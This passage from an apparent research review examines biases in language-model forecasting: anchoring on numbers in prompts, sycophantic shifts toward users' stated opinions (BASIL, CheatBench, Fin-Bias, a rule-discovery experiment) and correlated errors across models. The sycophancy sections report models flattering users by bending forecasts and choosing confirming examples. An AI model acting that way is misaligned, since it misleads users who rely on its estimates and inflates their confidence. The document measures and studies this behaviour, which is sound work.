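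The models' written reasoning had a similar slant. The word "capture" appeared 143 times for Russia and 16 times for Ukraine, and "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times, with no equivalent for Ukraine. Some imbalance is natural when the questions are about Russian advances. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to why a model changed its forecast.

In 64% to 72% of the cases where the added material raised a forecast, the market price did not rise. The researchers treat this as evidence that the texts were misleading, partly because a model that already had the outcomes showed the same error rate. But only three of the 65 questions resolved yes, so most prices had to fall toward zero eventually, and even random increases would probably have been wrong more than half the time. The growth in the average gap is better evidence of a bias in one direction.

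Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the average gap only from 3.4 to 3.2 points. It also made two of the models less accurate on diplomatic questions, apparently because the sources contained little about diplomacy.

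## How far does a number in the prompt pull the forecast?

A number in the prompt can pull a forecast toward itself, even if the number has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists first found this effect, called anchoring, in people. In a classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw it stop at 65 gave higher estimates than those who saw it stop at 10. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeats this experiment with language models.

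The usual measure is the anchoring index, which compares answers to the same question after a high and a low number:

anchoring index = (average answer after high anchor − average answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a product will launch on time. Its answers average 52% when the prompt mentions the number 80 and 40% when it mentions 20. The index is (52 − 40) / (80 − 20) = 12/60 = 0.2. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that people typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.

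As with overreaction, the errors cancel out over many questions if high and low anchors are equally common. But if every user mentions a hopeful figure, all the forecasts shift toward optimism.

### When a forecast should move

Some numbers are evidence, such as an expert's estimate or a market price, and a good forecaster should move toward them. How far depends on how reliable they are. If the model's own estimate and the number have independent errors and neither is biased, the best weight on the number is:

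weight = (model's typical error)² / ((model's typical error)² + (number's typical error)²)

If the model's own forecast and the number in the prompt are both typically wrong by 10 points, the number should get a weight of 0.5. If the number is typically wrong by 30 points and the forecast still by 10, the number's weight should be 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.1. An index of 0.2 would be too low in the first case and too high in the second. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the answer, so any index above 0 is an error.

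Market prices deserve a lot of weight. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested forecasting systems on 200 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Forecasts were scored on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Repeating the market price or crowd forecast scored 81.5, or a Brier score of about 0.034. Murphy's best system, which saw the price, searched the web and kept a running summary of the evidence, scored 83.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

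A simpler version of the system also saw the price but kept no summary. It scored 78.9 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79.1 with Gemini 3 Flash and 80.4 with GPT-5.4, so all three models would have scored higher by submitting the price as their forecast. The gaps are small for 200 questions, but they suggest that the models gave the price too little weight. Telling the models to resist anchoring might have made their forecasts worse.

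### Experiments with high and low numbers

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. Sixty questions had two steps. The model first said whether, for example, Norway had more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated the number. The other 40 began with an irrelevant statement. For example, the model read that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and was then asked the weight of a pelican. The researchers asked each model most questions 100 times per condition. They counted a question as anchored if the change in the model's answers was both statistically significant and large, meaning an index above 0.4 for the two-step questions or an average change of more than 20% for the others.

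| Model | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 68% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 33% | 5% | 22% |

The stronger models were much better at ignoring irrelevant numbers, but the two-step questions still changed their answers fairly often. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because someone who asks whether there are more than 2,500 fjords has probably chosen a plausible figure. The results for irrelevant numbers may overstate anchoring, because the 20% rule counts a change in any direction, so an answer that moved away from 114 could also count as anchored.

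Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated the two kinds of anchor more cleanly by attributing the same numbers to a random-number generator in one version and to a "reliable reference source" in the other. (*AnchorBench*, a 2026 benchmark that Jhang cites, also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors.) Each of the 50 questions had a known answer, and the anchors were that answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. If the answer was 900, the anchors were 1,350 and 600. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so it measures ratios instead of differences.

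When the anchors were random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, so its answers were about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without its reasoning mode, had an index of 0.946. Its answers were about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor, which was 2.25 times the low one, so the model was almost copying the random number.

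These tests probably make strong models look more resistant to anchors than they would be in forecasting. A model that can recall the answer can give it regardless of the number in the prompt, and GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash recalled so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for them. A question about next year has no known answer to recall. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that models with low confidence are susceptible to anchors even when their answers are accurate, while confident models can resist them even when wrong.

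### Do stronger and reasoning models anchor less?

Studies disagree about whether stronger models, or models that reason more, anchor less. The two reasoning models had the lowest anchoring rates in Huang and colleagues' test. Jhang reports that reasoning models also anchored less in the simulated price negotiations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025). But Jhang also cites an experiment by Lou and Sun in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied how much seven models reasoned before answering and found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring, though it used only five anchoring questions.

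The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared different models, and their reasoning models were also far larger than most of the others and probably knew more. GPT-4o, a large model without a reasoning mode, had a rate of 27%, compared with 25% and 22% for the reasoning models, a difference of only a few questions. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tests reasoning more directly because it varied the amount of reasoning within each model.

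The kind of anchor matters too. Lou and Sun used facts and expert opinions as hints, according to Huang and colleagues. A strong model that moves toward an expert's opinion may be weighing evidence correctly, so strong models' continued movement toward the hints in that experiment does not prove that they are as easily misled by irrelevant numbers as weaker ones. There is fairly good evidence that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant numbers. It is much less clear whether they also give informative numbers the right weight, because testing this requires knowing how reliable each number is.

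### What happens inside the model

Researchers can trace an anchor's influence with activation patching. They run a model on two prompts that differ only in the anchor, copy part of the model's internal activity from the first run into the second, and check whether the second answer moves back toward the first. If it does, that part of the model helps carry the anchor's influence.

Huang and colleagues used ten questions to trace the influence of an anchor, a number in the prompt, through the 32 successive layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The influence appeared in the early layers and faded before the middle. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it arises while the model is still combining neighbouring words and numbers.

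That does not hold for every model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used a faster approximation of patching to trace 100 questions through Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question had nine answer options and followed a sentence about a slot machine's number, which the control version replaced with a string of Xs. The most important connections were in the early layers of Llama but in the middle and late layers of Qwen.

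The anchor's influence also spread across connections between parts of the model. The researchers kept the highest-ranked connections as they were without the anchor and let the anchor affect everything else. This scored 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that even a small set of connections restores the original result. Keeping whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. The difference is partly because connections are smaller units, but the result suggests that no single component could be switched off to remove the anchor's influence.

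Each model used nearly the same connections for high and low anchors. But post-training changed which connections mattered most, so a fix designed for a base model might not work in the chat version. Post-training also strengthened the anchoring effect in Qwen. The published shifts imply an anchoring index of about 0.25 for Qwen's base model and 0.34 for its chat model, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for Llama's.

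Valencia-Clavijo used a simpler method that requires only the prompt and the answer probabilities: split the prompt into four parts, run the model on all 16 combinations, and average how much adding the anchor changes each answer's probability. In six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, higher anchors mostly led to higher estimates. But the anchor's measured contribution did not always rise with the estimates, so the size of a shift does not reliably show how much the number itself contributed.

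Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that anchoring is mathematically unavoidable in models that read from left to right. Their proof starts from the fact that an earlier number leaves a trace in the model's internal state when the model processes the question, but later steps can cancel that trace before it affects the answer. Their estimate of the minimum effect is also impossible for yes-or-no questions, because it implies that the answer contains at least 3.2 nats (a unit of information) about the anchor, and a yes-or-no answer can contain at most 0.69. Their tests do show that anchoring was common in older models, with rates of 42% for GPT-4 and 39% for Claude 3.

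### Target prices, budgets and deadlines

Many real forecasting questions contain an anchor in their wording, though it is rarely as obvious as a number from a slot machine. "Will inflation be above 3%?" has the same form as the first step of the two-step procedure, and a user who then asks for the inflation rate in the same chat has carried out both steps. Search results can add more numbers, such as analysts' target prices for a stock.

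Prices are the best-studied case. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested several models in a pricing scenario and found an anchoring index of about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same answers whatever the anchor, which is evidence that anchoring is not inevitable. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), users suggested a price and then asked "Are you sure?" Claude often adopted the suggested price, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT changed its recommendation more cautiously. Here the number came with social pressure, so the effect is not purely anchoring.

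Last year's figure is an informative anchor, and how much weight it should get depends on how persistent the series is. Overreacting to last year's sales therefore means anchoring on them too strongly.

Researchers have studied budgets and deadlines less than prices. A manager might ask, "We have a budget of £2 million. What will the project cost?" The budget is evidence, since the people who set it may know the project well. But if they assumed that everything would go smoothly, giving the budget too much weight would make the cost forecast too low. Similarly, a deadline could make a forecast of the project's duration too short. This anchoring would look like optimism in the results, because hopeful planners underestimate both cost and time.

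Earlier judgments can act as anchors too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models rated answers lower when given information about a previous score than when not given it. That information also included a request for a revision, so the number was not the only possible cause. A forecasting system that gives one model another's probability could have the same problem. Alur and colleagues' system may partly avoid this because, according to Murphy, its supervising model receives the other copies' reasoning but not their probabilities.

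A user can measure the effect by asking for the same forecast in separate chats and changing only the number. Suppose a model forecasts that a project will take 7 months when the prompt gives a deadline of 4 months, and 8.8 months when the deadline is 10 months. The index is the change in the forecast divided by the change in the deadline, or 1.8 / 6 = 0.3. The index should be close to 0 if the deadline was chosen without any knowledge of the work.

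### Which remedies work?

Simple instructions have mostly failed to prevent anchoring. Jhang reports that in Lou and Sun's experiment, anchoring persisted when models were told to ignore the hint or to reason step by step. Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from many angles instead, so that no single one dominates.

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of SynAnchors questions that were still anchored.

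| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Provide background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Let the model revise its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tune on unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Have the model set a standard, then answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The last remedy, a form of structured reasoning, helped Llama most. In Qwen, it reduced anchoring on the two-step questions from 43% to 35% but increased it on the irrelevant-number questions from 35% to 50%. The changes from fine-tuning amount to only a few questions and could be due to chance.

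*The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The instruction reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions, but the reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Asking a model for several estimates can weaken or strengthen an anchor's effect. Jhang had models give five estimates with weights that added up to 1, then took the weighted average. For Qwen3-8B, the index for random anchors fell from 0.946 to 0.338. For gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.039 to 0.197, so the gap between its answers after high and low anchors grew from about 3% to 17%. The index may have risen because a model that would otherwise give one confident answer includes values closer to the anchor when it has to list five, but Jhang did not test this explanation.

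Reducing anchoring doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In a small pilot, Jhang asked GPT-4o-mini for five estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. The gap between its answers after high and low anchors fell from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. But in a larger test with four other models and no anchors, the shorter scale increased the average error on probability problems by 6.8 points.

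Leaving an irrelevant number out of the prompt is the surest way to keep it from affecting the forecast. Leaving out an informative number can make the forecast less accurate, since Murphy found that showing the system the market price substantially improved its accuracy. A user can instead get a forecast without the number and then average the forecast and the number using a chosen weight, so that the user at least knows how much the number counts.

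## Does the forecast bend toward what the user believes?

People often reveal what they expect when they ask for a forecast. If a founder writes "I think our launch will go well, but what are the chances?", the forecast may move toward the founder's opinion. Some movement can be justified, because the founder may know things about the launch that the system doesn't. Sycophancy means giving the user's opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence, so measuring it requires some idea of how much weight the opinion deserves.

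### When agreeing with the user is reasonable

An opinion is evidence if people express it more often when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a system gives a project a 50% chance of finishing on time, and the project's manager then says it will finish on time. If managers say this for 80% of the projects that finish on time and 40% of those that don't, the statement doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, and the forecast should rise to 67%. If managers say it for every project, the statement carries no information and the forecast should stay at 50%. Raising the forecast to 67% is sycophantic only in the second case.

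Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, measured how users' suggestions affect the accuracy of models' forecasts. They showed four models the opening parts of 800 conversations, such as negotiations and attempts at persuasion, and asked how each conversation would end (for example, whether the two sides would reach a deal). The table shows the change in the models' accuracy, in percentage points, when the user suggested an answer.

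| Model | All suggestions wrong | 25% right | 75% right | All suggestions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −45 | −28 | +11 | +31 |
| Mistral 7B | −39 | −19 | +23 | +42 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −38 | −22 | +13 | +29 |
| Qwen2 72B | −21 | −10 | +8 | +18 |

A straight line between the two middle columns gives a break-even point between 48% and 61%, depending on the model. Users improve the forecasts if they are right more often than that and worsen them if they are right less often. Accuracy therefore depends on the users as well as the model, so a very sycophantic model can score well if its users are well informed. Accuracy also can't be used to check a forecast about next year, because the outcome isn't known yet.

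### How BASIL separates the user from the opinion

*Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) introduces BASIL, a test that doesn't require known outcomes. It compares a model's answers to three versions of a question. In the part about conversations, the model reads the beginning of an exchange and a possible development, such as both speakers being willing to compromise.

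- **No opinion.** The prompt states the development as a fact and asks for the probability of a deal.
- **A third party's opinion.** A person with a common first name believes there will be a deal because of the development.
- **The user's opinion.** The prompt is the same, except that it begins "I believe".

The last two versions contain the same opinion and the same reason for it, so if a model gives a higher probability when the user holds the opinion, the difference comes from who holds it.

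BASIL measures these differences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. On this scale, a piece of evidence should cause the same shift wherever the forecast starts. In percentage points, the same evidence moves a forecast of 50% much further than one of 95%.

Suppose a model forecasts 60% when the prompt contains no opinion, 66% when it contains a third party's opinion, and 75% when the same opinion is the user's. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.66 and 1.10. The third party's opinion raises the log-odds by about 0.25, which may be a reasonable response to evidence. Attributing the opinion to the user raises them by another 0.44, which makes the odds about one and a half times as high.

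All six standard models in the study shifted further toward the user. When the researchers asked directly for a probability, the extra shift in log-odds was 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.16 for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. These shifts would move a 50% forecast to 54%, 60% and 76%. The size of the shift depends on the method. When the researchers sampled five answers per question, the shifts ranged only from 0.18 to 0.56.

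These figures combine conversation forecasts with judgments about whether actions are moral or socially acceptable, so they are only partly about forecasting. Sicilia and colleagues' accuracy results are more direct evidence that a user's view changes predictions of how conversations end, but they don't include a third-party comparison.

The wording of the opinion also matters. In a small test with Llama-3.2-3B, saying that a third party "thinks" something will happen lowered the log-odds by 0.11 compared with giving no opinion, while saying that they are "pretty sure" raised the log-odds by 0.25. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of the third party added 0.59 with the first wording and 0.86 with the second.

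It seems odd that agreement from a third party would lower a forecast. This is possibly because the version with no opinion presents the development as a fact, while the other two present it only as somebody's reason for a belief. Comparing the third party with the user avoids this problem. However, a user who supplies a conversation may have taken part in it and know more than a stranger would, so some of the extra weight given to the user's opinion could be justified.

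BASIL also checks whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. It asks for the chance of a deal, the chance of the development, and the chance of the development if there is a deal. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a deal, given the development, that these answers imply. For example, suppose the chance of a deal is 50%, the chance that the speakers are willing to compromise is 40%, and the chance that they are willing if there is a deal is 60%. The chance of a deal if they are willing is then 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 75%.

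A sycophantic shift does not always harm an individual forecast. A model that answers 65% has reacted too little to the development. If the user's opinion then raises the answer to 75%, the forecast becomes more consistent, but for a bad reason. In most of the models Atwell and colleagues tested, the user's opinion usually reduced the error where the model had reacted too little to the evidence and increased it where the model had reacted too much.

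### How far current models move

The BASIL models are mostly small or old. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine newer models for their best estimate of the probability of uncertain events. Some prompts also mentioned the user's belief or financial interest. The score is the change in the average forecast divided by the largest possible change in that direction. A rise from 60% to 64% scores 10%, because it is 4 of a possible 40 points.

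Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 9%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10%, GPT-6 Sol scored 12%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 16% and Kimi K3 scored 20%. The highest score in the test was 35%. The best current models move only modestly toward the user's opinion on average. Because the score has no third-party comparison, it counts even a reasonable response to that opinion as sycophancy.

### Pleasing the user or using the context?

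The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models learn it during post-training. People compare a model's answers and tend to rate those that agree with them higher. Training on those ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. In their view, models revise their answers in response to any claim in the prompt, and sycophancy is a case of giving an unsupported claim too much weight.

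Researchers gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions that the models normally answered correctly. Each prompt added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted that answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

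To test whether the models were trying to please whoever read the answer, the researchers told them in one version that the user would see it, and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both, which is evidence against that explanation. But approval may still have played a part in training, since a habit learned from ratings could persist even when the user won't see the answer. Both versions also told the model that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please.

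An unsupported claim was still more persuasive when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as in BASIL. A general tendency to follow claims in the prompt does not explain that gap, but training on human ratings could. Both explanations may therefore be partly right.

Shapira and colleagues also compared how readily each model accepted suggestions. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so these figures are not error rates.

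Neither model was good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. Even if Opus 5 accepted none of the credible source's wrong answers, it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the source's wrong answers. Opus 5 looks less sycophantic partly because it is less likely to accept any suggestion, whether correct or wrong.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar drawback. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to accept a credible source's suggestion. In two small open models, the researchers then set 1,000 of the billions of internal weights to zero, using only examples of sycophancy to choose which ones. The edited models deferred to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

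When the researchers selected weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and useful updating seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

All of these were factual questions, not forecasts. A model may know the answer to a factual question and stick to it, but nobody knows the answer to a question about next year. Models may therefore defer to the user more easily on forecasts. Sometimes they should, because a user's informed opinion is worth more when the model has little information of its own.

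The two explanations make different predictions about forecasts:

| Change to the prompt | If models mainly try to please | If models mainly follow claims |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger gives the opinion instead of the user | Much smaller shift | Similar shift |
| The user has money at stake but gives no opinion | Shift toward the outcome the user wants | Little shift |
| The user won't see the forecast | Smaller shift | Same shift |
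| A reliable source contradicts the user | Forecast stays near the user's view | Forecast follows the source |

CheatBench tested the effect of a financial interest, but its published score averages that effect with the effect of a stated belief, so the score cannot show either effect separately. Running the other comparisons on forecasts would be straightforward.

### Analysts' ratings and the purpose of a forecast

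Financial studies have tested models on real forecasting problems, though not with the user's own opinion. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each beginning with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Models gave their own rating after reading a report in one of three versions: with the analyst's rating, without it, or with a fake rating that differed from the original. The table shows how often the models' ratings matched.

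| Model | Matched analyst, rating removed | Matched analyst, rating shown | Matched fake rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

A model would sometimes match the fake rating even if it ignored it. When GPT-5.1 saw no rating, it disagreed with the analyst in about 13% of cases, so its own judgment could explain matches with the fake rating in at most about 13% of cases. It matched in 33.5%, which suggests that one false sentence changed its answer in roughly a fifth of the reports. Gemma-7B's own disagreements with the analysts could account for all of its matches.

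The analysts rated 72% of the stocks bullish and only 0.3% bearish. Hu and Zhao classified the stocks by their later returns, with 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. Given how often GPT-5.1 agreed with the analysts, it must have called about two-thirds of the stocks bullish when it saw their ratings, and well over half even when it didn't. Most of its bullish lean therefore came from the text of the reports rather than the ratings.

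Following the analysts did not make the forecasts accurate. GPT-5.1 chose the right category 33.0% of the time with the rating and 33.6% without it, while the analysts were right 33.1% of the time. Calling every stock neutral would have been right 40% of the time. When the researchers deleted every sentence with strongly opinionated words, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose only to 34.2%.

A user can also influence a forecast without giving an opinion, by explaining what the forecast is for. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and score how positive the business outlook was. In half of the prompts, they added one sentence to explain that the score would later help predict the company's stock return for that month.

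The researchers compared the fifth of companies with the highest scores to the fifth with the lowest. Before the model's knowledge cutoff, the top group returned 1.55 percentage points more per month than the bottom group when the prompt revealed the purpose, and 1.07 points more when it did not. After the cutoff, the gaps were 2.27 and 2.24 points, so revealing the purpose made almost no difference. Revealing it probably led the model to draw more on what it had learned about past returns, which does not help predict future ones.

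Cao and colleagues compare this effect to sycophancy because in both cases the model responds to hints about what the user wants. The comparison is only partial, because the prompt expressed no hope that any stock would rise, and the tests used the companies' rankings, which show that the order of the scores changed but not whether the scores became more optimistic. The main lesson for forecasting is that a prompt which explains the purpose can look better in tests on past data but give no benefit on new questions.

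### Opposite forecasts from one system

Sycophancy can make a system mislead each of its users while its average forecast looks unbiased. Suppose a merger has a 50% chance of going through, and a system answers 50% when the prompt contains no opinion. It tells a hopeful shareholder 62% and a worried employee 38%. The average is still 50%, but each user's forecast is off by 12 points in the direction of what they already believed.

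A test with neutrally worded questions would not detect a shift toward the user's opinion, because the questions don't include one. A system could show no measurable bias in a forecasting tournament and still match each user's optimism or pessimism. If the user gives their opinion as a number, such as "I'd say 80%", anchoring may add to the effect.

The errors cancel only if the two kinds of user are equally common and the system responds to both equally. Founders who ask about their own companies are probably more hopeful than not, so the forecasts they receive would be too high on average. A system that responded more strongly to doubt than to hope would lower the average instead. If the neutral forecast is 40%, and the system moves it 4% of the way to 100% for believers and 28% of the way to 0% for doubters, believers would receive about 42% and doubters about 29%. With equal numbers of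 each, the average would be about 36%, or four points below the neutral forecast.

A user can measure the shift by asking the same question in three new chats, once with no opinion, once with "I think this will happen" and once with "I think this won't happen". If the answers are 55%, 70% and 35%, the forecast depends heavily on an opinion given without reasons, and 55% is the best guide to what the system would estimate by itself. Repeating the test with the opinion attributed to a stranger, as in BASIL, would show how much of the shift is due to the opinion being the user's.

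### How users count their own opinion twice

The danger is greater when a user treats the system's answer as a second opinion. Suppose a user has no reason to favour either outcome at first, then finds evidence that supports odds of 3:1, or 75%. The user mentions this view to a system that has no information of its own, and the system answers 75%. If that answer were based on separate evidence of the same strength, the user could multiply the odds (3 × 3 = 9) and conclude that the chance is 90%. But the system has only repeated the user's opinion, so the right figure is still 75%, and a user who multiplies the odds counts the same evidence twice.

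Batista and Griffiths (2026) give a more general argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They imagine a user who updates beliefs correctly and tells a chatbot which hypothesis they favour. An unbiased chatbot provides examples of how the world really works, so the user gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic one provides examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true.

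The user takes these examples for independent evidence and becomes more confident with each one. But users' beliefs remain exactly as accurate as before, on average over all the hypotheses they might have started with. The user's only mistake is to assume the chatbot chose its examples without regard to the hypothesis, so the argument doesn't depend on wishful thinking.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers were even, and everyone first saw the example 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

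With the chatbot's normal behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the examples came from a list of random even numbers, regardless of the participant's guess, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. When the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each guess, the results were close to those for its normal behaviour, as 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points.

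Uneven dropout weakens the comparison. About 16% of the participants who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, the measured difference in confidence could be somewhat too large or too small. The participants were also solving a puzzle rather than making a forecast, but a forecasting system that looks for reasons why the user might be right could mislead in the same way, even if every reason it finds is true.

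The simplest protection is to get the system's forecast before the user gives an opinion. A new chat is better than a long one, since earlier messages may already have revealed what the user hopes for. Asking several systems does not solve the problem if every prompt contains the same opinion. If the user has relevant information, it is better to give the facts without the conclusion. For example, "the supplier has confirmed the delivery date" is evidence the system can use, while "I'm confident we'll launch on time" mostly encourages it to agree.

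## How independent are AI systems built by different companies?

A user who doubts one system's forecast can check it against a forecast from another company's system. The check is useful only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both are 10 percentage points too high on the same questions, their agreement makes the forecast look more reliable without making it more accurate.

Two systems are independent if one system's error on a question does not help predict the other's. They may still agree often, because accurate forecasters give similar answers. Disagreement does not prove independence either. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes weakly correlated errors, which make a group of forecasters useful, from mere spread among their estimates. A system that answered at random would disagree with all the others without adding any information.

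### How systems come to share errors

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can all learn a mistaken belief that is common on the web. Spiro suggests that this shared text, similar post-training, and the similar internal design of most language models may cause similar forecasting errors, but did not test any of the three.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested the open model Tulu 3 before and after training on preferences between answers, a form of post-training. They gave several copies of each version the same two-choice quiz questions. After this training, the correlation between the copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Such training therefore makes one model repeat its own mistakes more consistently. The experiment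 does not show that it makes different companies' models more alike, though that could happen if the companies reward similar answers.

Developers also increasingly use one model to write or label training data for another, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and the second model can pick up the first one's errors. Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

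Systems that search the web may read the same misleading pages. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues had models trade in a simulated market. When the models read eight pieces of mixed commentary each round, every order from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash was in the right direction. When all eight pieces falsely claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high, the shares of correct orders fell to 54%, 42% and 68%, respectively. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so some of the drop may come from following instructions.

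The user's prompt can have the same effect. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities, using a different version of the prompt in some runs. After they subtracted each model's average error on each question, the remaining errors within the same run still correlated at up to 0.65, which they attribute to the prompt versions. A user who pastes "I'm confident we'll launch on time" into three companies' systems could push all three forecasts in the same direction.

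### Do models give the same wrong answers?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared mistakes across more than 350 models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It compares pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
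|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On HELM, agreement was about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face, so choosing models from different companies removes only a small part of the agreement.

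The comparison with random answers exaggerates how unusual the agreement is, because test questions often contain one tempting wrong option. Suppose models that miss a question choose the tempting option 75% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 12.5% of the time. If two models choose independently and both miss a question, they will give the same wrong answer 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 59%, of the time, which is almost the Helm figure.

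Tempting wrong options may also explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors. An accurate model mostly misses the hardest questions, and on these almost every model may choose the same wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in question difficulty and treats all wrong answers alike.

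Goel and colleagues reached a similar result with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

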